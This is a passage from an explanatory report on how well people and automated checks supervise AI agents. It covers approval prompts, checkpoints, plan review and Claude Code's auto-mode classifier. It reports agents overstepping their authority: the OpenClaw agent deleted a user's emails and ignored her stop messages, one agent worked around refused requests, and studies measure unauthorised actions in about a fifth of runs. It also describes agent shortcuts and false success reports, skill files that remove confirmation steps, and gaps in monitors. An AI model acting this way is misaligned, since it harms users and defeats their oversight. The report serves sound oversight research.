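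Agents also act quickly, but most can pause, whereas a reactor keeps producing heat even after it shuts down. Swain and Guttmann put the chance of human error at 90 per cent five minutes after a major loss of coolant and 10 per cent after half an hour, if automatic safety systems are working. They call these estimates speculative because no such accident had ever happened. Still, the estimates illustrate why an agent should stop by default when it calls for help, so that the person's first reaction doesn't have to be right.

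In SPAR-H, ample time would reduce the engineer's 50 per cent chance of error to 0.5 per cent. That is surely too optimistic for an agent task, because she can't learn what the company wanted just by having more time. She can also make fewer than two decisions an hour if each takes more than half an hour of her attention.

Plants also keep track of temporary changes, and this practice could transfer to agents more directly. Before maintenance, workers tag the valves they have moved from their normal positions, and they remove the tags after moving the valves back. According to a checklist in the handbook, up to three-quarters of undetected errors in valve positions arise while workers are restoring equipment, when independent verification is less likely. The checklist recommends looking at the valves themselves as well as the log entries and tags.

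The storage agent might similarly loosen access permissions to move some files and then fail to tighten them again. If software listed each temporary change, the engineer could check those changes at the end instead of reading all 1,000 actions. But the list would have to match the actual permissions. At one plant with an excellent tagging system, the person in charge sometimes got too busy to restore the valves, so he removed the tags and left the valves for someone else.

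## What do people catch when they supervise every step of an agent?

The 14 per cent catch rate in the earlier examples comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file, and that users who grew tired of clicking could switch the prompts off. In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check the default for most individual and team subscribers. The company supported the change with an experiment comparing the check with human approval.

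### One dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving the dangerous command did no damage.

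The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 sessions, or 13.6 per cent. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People added very little to the check. They refused about 5 per cent of the commands that it allowed, compared with 15 per cent of those that it blocked. The commands that got past the check seem to have been harder for people to catch too. The same kind of dependence between checks is why a second signature adds so little in a nuclear plant.

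The testers also did worse as sessions went on, catching about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This resembles the vigilance decrement, but testers who click quickly could also explain part of the fall, since they get through more prompts and may make up more of the group that reached 50.

If the fall is real, the earlier example overstated how many failures per-action approval catches. Suppose the engineer catches 17 per cent of failures in her first 50 prompts and 5 per cent in the other 950. If the ten failures are spread evenly through the storage job, she stops about 0.6 of them instead of 1.4. She then catches 0.2 failures per hour of reading instead of 0.5, or one every five hours.

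### Were the testers typical?

With more than a thousand testers, the 13.6 per cent figure has a margin of error of only about two percentage points. But the testers may not have behaved as they would at work. They had nothing of their own to lose, whereas an engineer who has looked after her company's files for years has good reason to read a command that deletes some of them. On the other hand, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, and the command was clearly dangerous. They might have caught even fewer subtle failures, such as a folder renamed with the wrong year.

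Each tester saw only one planted command, so the result is an average across people. Everyone might catch about one dangerous command in seven, or a seventh of people might catch nearly all of them and the rest almost none. The difference matters to a company because, in the second case, it could solve much of the problem by choosing its reviewers well.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was justifying a product change that relied on a check designed to block such commands. Other commands might have produced a smaller gap, but only a very lopsided selection would explain a difference of 75 percentage points. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post named after the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that constant approval doesn't keep people safe, but pointed out that the check still missed 11 per cent of the commands. He also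 wanted more independent confirmation of the separate claim that Claude Code now resists malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads.

Some evidence comes from people doing their own work. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, but the difference is in the same direction as in the experiment.

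The catch rate was much higher in a smaller experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people to supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which overreached. The 34 participants who approved or denied each action themselves stopped 142 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw, or 60 per cent.

Spotting seven failures in 18 actions is a very different task from spotting one among dozens of routine commands. People need less evidence to object when failures are common, and 18 prompts may be too few for clicking to become a habit. The experiments also used different people and different kinds of failure, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Still, a short list with many failures is more like a set of well-chosen checkpoints than the storage job's 1,000 prompts, and 60 per cent is the catch rate the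 earlier example assumed for checkpoints.

### What a high approval rate can hide

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic suggests that many of them click by reflex, but the approval rate alone doesn't prove this, because most proposed commands are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. In the storage job, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent. An engineer who approves 970 of that job's 1,000 actions might have refused all ten failures and 20 harmless actions, or she might have refused 30 actions at random and most likely caught none of the failures. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents, but this may be because people more often have a better idea of how to do a job than of how to run a simple command, such as listing the files in a folder.

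The approval rate and the experiment can be combined to estimate the testers' sensitivity and criterion. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, but if they refused 3 per cent, the share of prompts that users refuse in general, their sensitivity was about 0.8 and their criterion about 1.5. The lenient reviewer of the storage job had a sensitivity of 2.12 and a criterion of 1.06. On this rough estimate, the testers were reluctant to object and bad at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones. Approving prompts without reading them would have the same effect.

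Users' settings are better evidence that people don't think the prompts deserve their attention. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules are very broad. Some allow any command, and far more allow anything run through a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

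These settings undermine the main attraction of per-action approval, which is that the person sees every failure. A user with a broad rule may see far fewer failures and may not know which ones she is missing.

People may write such rules because so few prompts concern anything serious. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on the company's models. A model classified only 0.8 per cent of these actions as irreversible. At that rate, someone who approves 1,000 actions would see about eight that could not be undone.

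### What developers say about their approvals

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. They could choose more than one answer:

| How they handle requests | Share |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 48% |
| Skim them | 34% |
| Check the file that the request names | 32% |
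| Approve by default | 21% |
| Have become less careful over time | 34% |

One interviewee complained that approval defeats the purpose of a fast tool because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another, with a deadline three hours away, decided not to read anything.

Nearly half of these people say they read requests carefully, but in a different group, only about one tester in seven refused a dangerous command. Some testers may have read the command carefully and still misjudged it. But air traffic controllers didn't notice that monitoring had lowered their awareness, so self-reports of careful reading deserve some doubt.

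About 77 per cent of people say they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64 per cent say the same of requests they didn't expect. If they do, the engineer is more likely to save the invoices than to notice a misnamed folder. But 86 per cent of the testers approved a command that should have stood out.

Some software learns from a user's past decisions what to allow in future. Salerno and colleagues conclude that it could treat careless clicks as the user's considered wishes, because repeated approval may reflect tiredness or a deadline.

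Refusing an action doesn't always stop the failure behind it, either. One interviewee turned down several requests from an agent, which eventually stopped asking but carried on with the task. The interviewee concluded that it had worked around the refusals. If the engineer refuses to let the storage agent delete the invoices, it might move them to a folder that is automatically emptied every month, and they would still be lost.

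Developers who check an agent's code thoroughly don't necessarily check its actions as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 64 (61 per cent) often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67 per cent did so, a difference that could be due to chance. Some actions, such as reading a file of passwords, may leave no trace in the finished code, in which case even a thorough code review can't make up for a careless approval.

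The 61 per cent includes anyone who often does this for at least one of seven types of action, and some of those approvals may be sensible. For individual types, the share of all the developers ranged from 21 per cent (reading passwords and other sensitive files) to 36 per cent (using the internet or connected tools).

Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions without close review. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully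 than other developers did.

Developers who inspected diffs, which show what has changed in a file, were less likely to give unchecked approval to four of the most sensitive types of action, including destructive commands. Perhaps having something specific to look at makes it easier to be careful, or careful people may simply inspect more diffs. All these answers are self-reports from volunteers recruited mainly through LinkedIn and a paid survey site, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

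### Interruptions are not catches

Many people who give up on approving each action move to an arrangement in which they could watch the agent live. The February 2026 figures from Anthropic show this change as Claude Code users gain experience:

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which every action goes ahead automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | About 5% | About 9% |

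A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds. Anthropic interprets the figures as showing that experienced users shift from approving each step to monitoring the agent and intervening when necessary.

The interruptions show that some users pay attention at least some of the time, but not how many failures they catch. Anthropic had a model sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32 per cent, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had already got enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Even if every interruption that supplied context or a correction stopped a failure, experienced users would have caught failures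 in only about 3 per cent of turns. Nobody counted the failures in the turns that users did not interrupt, so there is no way to calculate a catch rate.

The rise from 5 to 9 per cent could have causes other than better monitoring. A new user who dislikes a command can refuse it at the prompt, but someone who has switched the prompts off has to interrupt the agent. Experienced users may also set harder tasks that need more correction. A fall in interventions would be just as ambiguous. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have had less to correct or been watching less.

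Users who turn on automatic approval may not be watching the agent. Watching everything would also take a lot of time. According to a later Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 sessions, people use Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week, half of a normal working week.

### Do people really watch?

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57 per cent of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, while only 20 per cent logged or audited its actions. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69 per cent said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, but 40 per cent said they let agents run with little active monitoring.

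Longer interviews suggest that "watching" an agent often means glancing at it occasionally. The 17 developers who spoke to Dhanorkar and colleagues in the summer of 2025 rarely monitored agents in real time, and most never chose to look at an agent's reasoning as it worked. When they did look, they skimmed it. They relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an agent taking unusually long. The researchers suspect this was partly because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly and were easy to check afterwards. People who give agents longer tasks might have more reason to monitor them, but would also have much more activity to follow.

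Some of these developers also found that noticing a mistake midway saved less work than they had hoped. Correcting the agent while it ran was unreliable, and one said they usually had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Restarting means the agent also has to redo the work it got right.

Samir Passi, a co-author of that study, also did fieldwork with Ranjit Singh in a computational biology laboratory that was testing how well agents do routine research tasks. Passi and Singh report in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) that the scientists examined each agent's results and trace (the record of its steps) after it finished, rather than watching it continuously.

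In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a light was on and when it was off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent them all. That fly was close to the group average, so the answer fell within the accepted range, and the scientists at first thought the agent had succeeded. They discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how it had reached the answer.

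Another task was to label whether a fly's leg was on the ground or swinging through the air at each moment of its walk. The lead researcher could check the labels quickly by graphing the positions of the left and right legs. These alternate as a fly walks, so one line should rise as the other falls. But the graph can look right even when every label is off by one video frame. This happens when an agent passes data between a programming language that counts from zero and one that counts from one. The code runs without an error message, so someone watching live would see nothing unusual unless they already knew to look for this mistake.

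A full trace may contain the evidence but be too long to follow. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that had to find which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. Someone reviewing the messages afterwards can stop and reread, but someone watching live has to decide what matters while the agents keep working and changing their plans. Passi and Singh therefore recommend showing people a few cues that matter for the task, like the graph of the fly's legs, rather than everything the agent does.

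### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a controlled test of live watching. The study used 16 websites built to trick visitors, each with a different trap, such as a box already ticked to share personal data. Twenty-two people each completed eight tasks alone and supervised eight performed by Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent. They supervised by watching recordings; letting a video play counted as approval, and skipping it counted as disagreement.

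In Tang and colleagues' study, people who supervised the agent avoided the traps more often in ten of the 16 tasks and less often in two. In the other four, everyone avoided the trap with or without supervision. Tang and colleagues write that supervision made people less likely to fall for the traps in 14 tasks, which is slightly more than these results support. Averaged across the tasks, avoidance rose from 72 per cent to 85 per cent. With about 11 people per task in each condition, one person's choice could change a task's result by nine percentage points.

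These figures compare supervisors with people working alone, so they don't show how much the supervisors added to the agent. When the researchers tested Operator by itself, it avoided 11 of the traps and stopped to ask the user about the other five. In the first 11 tasks, a supervisor could succeed by leaving it alone. The other five say more about human judgement:

| Trap | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
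|---|---|---|
| Harmful default settings | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |

Supervisors avoided these traps 54 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent for people working alone. Participants almost always examined what the agent was doing when it asked them to confirm, so looking was often not enough to avoid a trap. A request made only at a sensitive step is a checkpoint, so the improvement may come more from these requests than from continuous watching.

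Supervisors did better partly because they were quick to object. They often abandoned a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions, even if they hadn't spotted the trap. In signal detection terms, they had lowered their criterion, but the researchers didn't count false alarms. Skipping a video also had no consequences for the supervisors, whereas a real customer who abandons a purchase has to start again or do without.

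Supervision also narrowed people's attention. Participants reported noticing nothing manipulative 66 per cent of the time when supervising and 59 per cent when working alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked, and one said they "did not even see other ones". This narrow focus makes drift particularly hard to catch, because noticing it depends on considering what the agent should have been doing instead.

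The display made matters worse by showing the agent's written plan beside its actions on the page. Eight participants described switching between the two, often missing actions as the page changed. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Similarly, the engineer watching the storage agent would have little time to both follow its commands and work out the reasons for them, because a new command appears every five seconds.

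## What do people catch when they review only a few points?

The earlier comparison of per-action approval with 20 checkpoints assumed that a reviewer would catch 60 per cent of the failures at each checkpoint. In experiments where people reviewed finished work, they caught between 39 and 65 per cent.

### Plans

Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans and 3 per cent of permission prompts, which suggests that they pay more attention to plans. Plans are also easier to review, because a plan arrives once and describes the whole task, whereas a prompt shows one command out of many.

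But the rejection rate for plans, like the approval rate for prompts, doesn't measure the share of faults that users catch. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the plans were faulty, and a user may reject a sound plan because reading it reminds her of something she forgot to ask for.

Plans contain some evidence of what will go wrong. *CURA* (2026) describes a program that monitors agents operating a computer through its screen and estimates the risk that a run will fail. The paper reports that, using evidence available at the planning stage, the program rates a failing run as riskier than a successful one about 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A person might do better or worse, but many failures probably leave little sign in the plan.

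*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a direct comparison of oversight methods. The study tested four strategies with 48 people on live websites, varying how the work was divided between person and agent and how closely the person was involved. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not improve people's success at correcting such actions to the same degree once they were visible. Whether people intervened depended both on the controls they had and on whether they could recognise that a risky moment needed their judgement.

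Plan review may therefore work mainly by preventing failures, and yield doesn't include prevented failures. Suppose a good plan cuts the failures in the storage job from ten to six, and the engineer then reviews every action for approval and catches 14 per cent of the failures. She catches 0.8 failures instead of 1.4, so her yield falls, but the number that get through also falls, from 8.6 to 5.2. A fair comparison has to include the four failures the plan prevented.

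Some choices come up only after the agent starts work, so a plan can't settle them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that lets users edit its plan before it starts. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. It assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which affected the price. Only two people noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching then.

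### Finished answers

In the same study, participants ran three tasks at once and came back to check the results. Of 31 completed attempts, 16 ended with a wrong result. In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed but still didn't get the right answer. Another participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping cart, and believed it, although the cart held only two.

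In the next study, the researchers prepared three kinds of summary and asked people whether the agent's finished answer was right. The last column of this table shows the number of wrong answers people recognised divided by their total reviewing time, including time spent on right answers.

| Summary | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers accepted | Time per answer | Wrong answers recognised per hour |
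|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes | 2.4 |
| Short text linked to evidence | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes | 3.2 |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes | 2.9 |

The list had the highest catch rate, but the short text had a slightly better yield because people read it faster. The flowchart was worst on both measures. People who wrongly accepted an answer often explained that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". An agent can follow sensible steps and still carry one out badly, so an engineer who approved the plan may be too easily reassured by seeing the agent follow it. The comparison between summaries is rough because each came with different tasks and people were thinking aloud as they worked.

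The researchers then built an interface that combined the list with links into the full trace, and compared it with Magentic-UI's existing display. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong. The reported averages imply these counts:

| | Existing display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers found | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
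| Average time when the person found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after missing an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People who found an error did so faster with the new interface, by 0.65 standard deviations. Overall accuracy rose only from 73 to 77 per cent (an effect of 0.18), entirely because people rejected fewer correct answers. People who missed an error were more confident in their wrong judgement with the new interface, by 0.85 standard deviations. The study had only 12 participants, so all these effects are uncertain, and the confidence interval for the gain in speed includes zero.

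The green ticks beside completed requirements may explain some of the extra confidence. The researchers prepared the list from the agent's own account, so it showed a tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement.

### Finished code

People also miss errors when they can run their own tests. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people used an agent to write short pieces of Python code. Each person had two tasks in which the agent's code contained a silent defect, which passed a compulsory test but broke one of the written requirements. They caught and repaired 28 of 71 such defects, or 39 per cent.

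Most of the failures did not come from a lack of checking:

| What the person did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked more than the compulsory test | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that would expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Repaired it | 26 |

Two more people repaired a defect without a targeted test. In one task, the code had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to check its work might not. In 25 of the 65 tasks, people checked the work in general but didn't check anything specific, which was the largest drop between steps. This agrees with the evidence from nuclear control rooms that people do better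 with a particular question.

Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 per cent of the tasks where they missed the defect. They spent 10.8 minutes on average when they caught it and 5.8 when they missed it, though they must have spent some of the extra time on the repair. Advanced programmers caught 57 per cent of the defects and beginners 17 per cent, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A company choosing reviewers should therefore look for people who know the work rather than people who use agents a lot.

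Learning about their mistakes seemed to help participants. After three tasks, they saw how their solutions had done, and their catch rate rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second. They checked about as often in both rounds but targeted their checks better in the second. Practice may explain part of the gain. A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The group with a correct task in between had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

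If the engineer caught 39 per cent instead of 60 at her 20 checkpoints, she would stop 1.6 failures an hour, still about three times as many as with per-action approval. But that example allowed three minutes for each check, and participants here spent nearly eight minutes on a task with a silent defect. At eight minutes a check, she would stop 0.6 failures an hour, barely more than the 0.5 with per-action approval. The eight minutes include instructing the agent and repairing the code, so checking alone would take less time, but the advantage of checkpoints still depends on checks being quick as well as accurate.

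### Where to put the checkpoints

Between the plan and the finished work, someone has to decide which moments deserve a person's attention. There are four common rules:

| The agent has to ask when | Works well for | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| An action is hard to undo | Deleting the invoices | Drift through steps that can each be undone |
| An action costs or changes more than a set amount | Large payments and mass deletions | Small actions that add up |
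| The agent is unsure | Ambiguous requests | Confident mistakes |
| The agent finishes a stage | Errors that would spoil later stages | Irreversible actions within a stage |

The case for requiring approval beforehand is strongest when an action is irreversible, because no later check can repair the damage. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists sending emails to outsiders, making payments, changing live databases and releasing code as examples. It argues that reviewing such actions afterwards isn't enough if they could leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. To limit delays, it suggests pausing only the work that depends on the held action. The storage agent could keep renaming folders while a deletion awaits approval.

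The important decision may come well before the irreversible step. The shopping agent in the study by Tang and colleagues asked for confirmation before placing an order, but it chose among several suitable options without consulting participants, which frustrated them. A person who sees only the final order may check the price and address without wondering what else was available.

Software can easily enforce a limit on cost or size, but the limit can fail badly if it applies to each action separately. Suppose the storage agent needs permission to delete more than 100 files at once. It could delete 1,080 files in 12 batches of 90 without asking. A limit on the total deleted since the last check would stop it at the second batch. Running totals also help with drift, for example if the agent must stop after changing 20 folders outside the area named in the plan.

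A rule that tells an agent to ask for help when it is uncertain works only if the agent recognises that it needs help. In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents, an agent that needs confirmation or more information can email a request to a human reviewer. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on tasks in which the agent could consult a simulated user at any time. Gemini 3.8 Flash consulted the user before finishing in 8 per cent of its runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 46 per cent. The same rule could therefore produce many more checkpoints with one model than with another.

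Users seem to like reviewing work at milestones. In *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026), 21 software engineers described how they wanted to oversee coding agents. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. Checks at milestones also limit how much work builds on an early mistake, which is why the intermediate checks tested by Zhou and colleagues saved time. But if the storage agent deletes the invoices halfway through a stage, the check at the end of that stage comes too late to prevent it.

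One rule can catch a step that another misses. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* recommends previewing the plan and then confirming any step that is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the normal scope. It also recommends deciding explicitly how to oversee payments, deletions, passwords, permission changes and messages to outsiders, which need not all be handled the same way.

Some choices will always be too small to justify an interruption, like the aquarium agent's assumption about where the family lived. If the agent lists such assumptions at the end, a person can reconsider them together, as long as the agent has not already taken irreversible actions based on them.

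### Checkpoints that never happen

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to". According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, this had worked for weeks on a test inbox. On her real inbox, the agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails without showing her a plan or waiting for approval.

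In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Yue explained that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software shortens the agent's record of the conversation to fit the model's limited memory. This removed her instruction. She noticed the deletions and wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent carried on. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

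The agent later told Yue that it remembered her rule and had broken it, but this is weak evidence against her explanation because her question had just restated the rule. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she also told other users she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find beforehand and might have missed some. Whatever the cause, both her checkpoint and her attempts to interrupt depended on the agent obeying a message.

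Zhang and colleagues measured how often agents go beyond what their user has authorised. They used 44 real incidents to build 286 tasks, each including an action that the agent could take but was not authorised to take. In one task, the agent was allowed to read a programming forum to solve a problem, but not to post there under the user's name. The researchers deliberately did not block any actions. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 per cent of 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5 to 26.6 per cent depending on the model and the software around it.

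Getting the model to reason for longer made almost no difference overall. A user who checked only whether the task was completed would have missed the overstepping that occurred in 19.1 per cent of completed runs. Agents that consulted the simulated user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for the rest. Asking may have helped, or the agents that asked may already have been more cautious. The simulated user also refused every proposal that went too far, which a tired person would not do.

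*SNARE* (2026), a separate test of coding agents, found unauthorised actions in 19.5 per cent of harmless tasks. The two rates are probably close by coincidence, since both depend on how tempting the researchers made their scenarios. Neither rate estimates how often agents overstep in ordinary use, but together they show that the problem isn't confined to one product.

Other people's instructions can also remove a checkpoint. Many users give their agents "skills", shared files of instructions for particular jobs. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, analysed 1.53 million English skill files. They estimate that about one in 17 contains an instruction that loosens human oversight, such as telling the agent to go ahead without confirmation. Seventy per cent of these instructions apply in all circumstances.

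Most instructions that loosen oversight seem intended for convenience rather than harm, and nearly three times as many skill files contain instructions that tighten it. But skills that run system commands or install software were more likely to loosen oversight than other skills with the same amount of text about it. If the engineer gave the storage agent a skill with an instruction to delete duplicates without asking, it would contradict her own instruction, and she might never have read the file. Sanko and Tian studied the text of the files and did not examine whether agents follow it.

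### Why software has to enforce a checkpoint

According to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), oversight of a running agent needs a limit on the agent's authority, a checkpoint suited to the risk, an independent basis for judgement, and the power to stop the action. Yue's instruction set a limit and a checkpoint, but nothing in the software stopped the agent from deleting emails before she answered.

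The difference arises because an agent's model produces text, including requests to run commands, and a separate program, often called the harness, carries those requests out. An instruction to ask first is only part of the text the model works from, so it can drop out during compaction, conflict with a skill, or have too little influence on what the model does next. If the harness holds every deletion request until a person approves it, like a hold point in a nuclear plant, a model that has lost the instruction can still request to delete an email, but the email isn't deleted unless the person approves.

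Shukla and colleagues compared the two approaches in a test of only 11 file changes, and another model judged which of them needed a check-in. They gave Claude Code written rules about when to check with a cautious developer, and it made two of the four check-ins that the rules required. Their own agent, Hedwig, applies its checks outside the model and made all four, plus two unnecessary ones. If skipped check-ins keep half of the failures from a reviewer, and she catches 60 per cent of those she sees, she catches only 30 per cent overall.

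Written instructions are still useful. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave Claude Code harmless tasks with and without a statement of what it was authorised to do. It overstepped in 17.1 per cent of the scenarios without the statement and in none with it. An instruction can prevent many bad requests while it remains in the agent's context, but the result also suggests how much could change if compaction removed it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) notes that the same research found far fewer unrequested actions with OpenHands, which asks before continuing, than with more permissive systems.

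Software can enforce only rules it can test. It can recognise a request for permanent deletion, but it can't reliably tell whether renaming a finance folder is part of a tidy-up. The engineer still has to explain the purpose of the job and check at a milestone whether the agent has drifted from it.

An enforced checkpoint may also have gaps. Many command-line tools have an option that skips their own confirmation, and Sanko and Tian found that skills most often loosen oversight through such options. A harness that checks only for the word "delete" may miss a command that overwrites a file. The company can close more of these gaps by setting the limit in the storage service. If the agent's account has no permission to delete or overwrite the invoices, the agent can't get around the limit by rewording the command. The engineer would use her own account for deletions she approves, and the agent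 must have no access to that account.

The stop control should work in the same way, by ending the program or withdrawing its access instead of sending the model another message. None of this ensures that the person reads what she approves. In Anthropic's experiment, the prompts appeared correctly, but testers still caught only 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands.

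## Can software watch and call a person only when needed?

A harness can pause every action that appears on a fixed list, but nobody can list all the dangerous commands in advance. In a mixed arrangement, a second AI model supervises continuously, reviewing the agent's actions and blocking the dangerous ones, and a person has checkpoints only for the few cases the model passes on. Claude Code's auto mode, the automated check that did much better than Anthropic's testers, works this way, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review.

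### How auto mode handles an action

Anthropic's *permission modes* sets out the order in which Claude Code deals with each action:

1. The user's own rules come first. A rule can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt, but auto mode ignores very broad permissions, such as one to run any Python command.
2. The agent can read files, and edit those in its working folder, without review. A few protected files, such as its own settings, are exceptions.
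3. Nearly everything else, including most shell commands, goes to a classifier, a separate model that allows or blocks the action.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually learns which rule it broke, and looks for a safer way to do the job.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's commands and the project's standing instructions. As Anthropic explains, it doesn't receive the agent's comments, so a persuasive but wrong reason for a deletion can't influence it. It doesn't receive the results of commands either, because a file or web page might contain hostile instructions. Without this context, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

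The review has two stages. A quick yes-or-no filter errs towards blocking, and the classifier then reasons at length about whatever the filter flagged. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions by its staff's agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overstepping actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

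The second stage removes about 95 per cent of the false alarms but lets more real failures through.

By default, the classifier blocks actions such as irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, mass deletion in cloud storage, and sending sensitive data to outsiders. A user can authorise many of these actions, but only with a specific request. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise overwriting a project's shared history, but a direct request to do so does. In the storage job, the classifier would probably block the deletion of the invoices. But renaming a folder with the wrong year breaks no rule, and a false report of success isn't an action. The 89 per cent catch rate in Anthropic's experiment is for clearly dangerous commands, so it doesn't apply to the ten failures in the storage job.

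When auto mode blocks a single action, Claude Code shows a notification and the agent tries something else, usually without calling a person. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and the permission prompts return, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. In automated runs where nobody can answer a prompt, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent keeps working.

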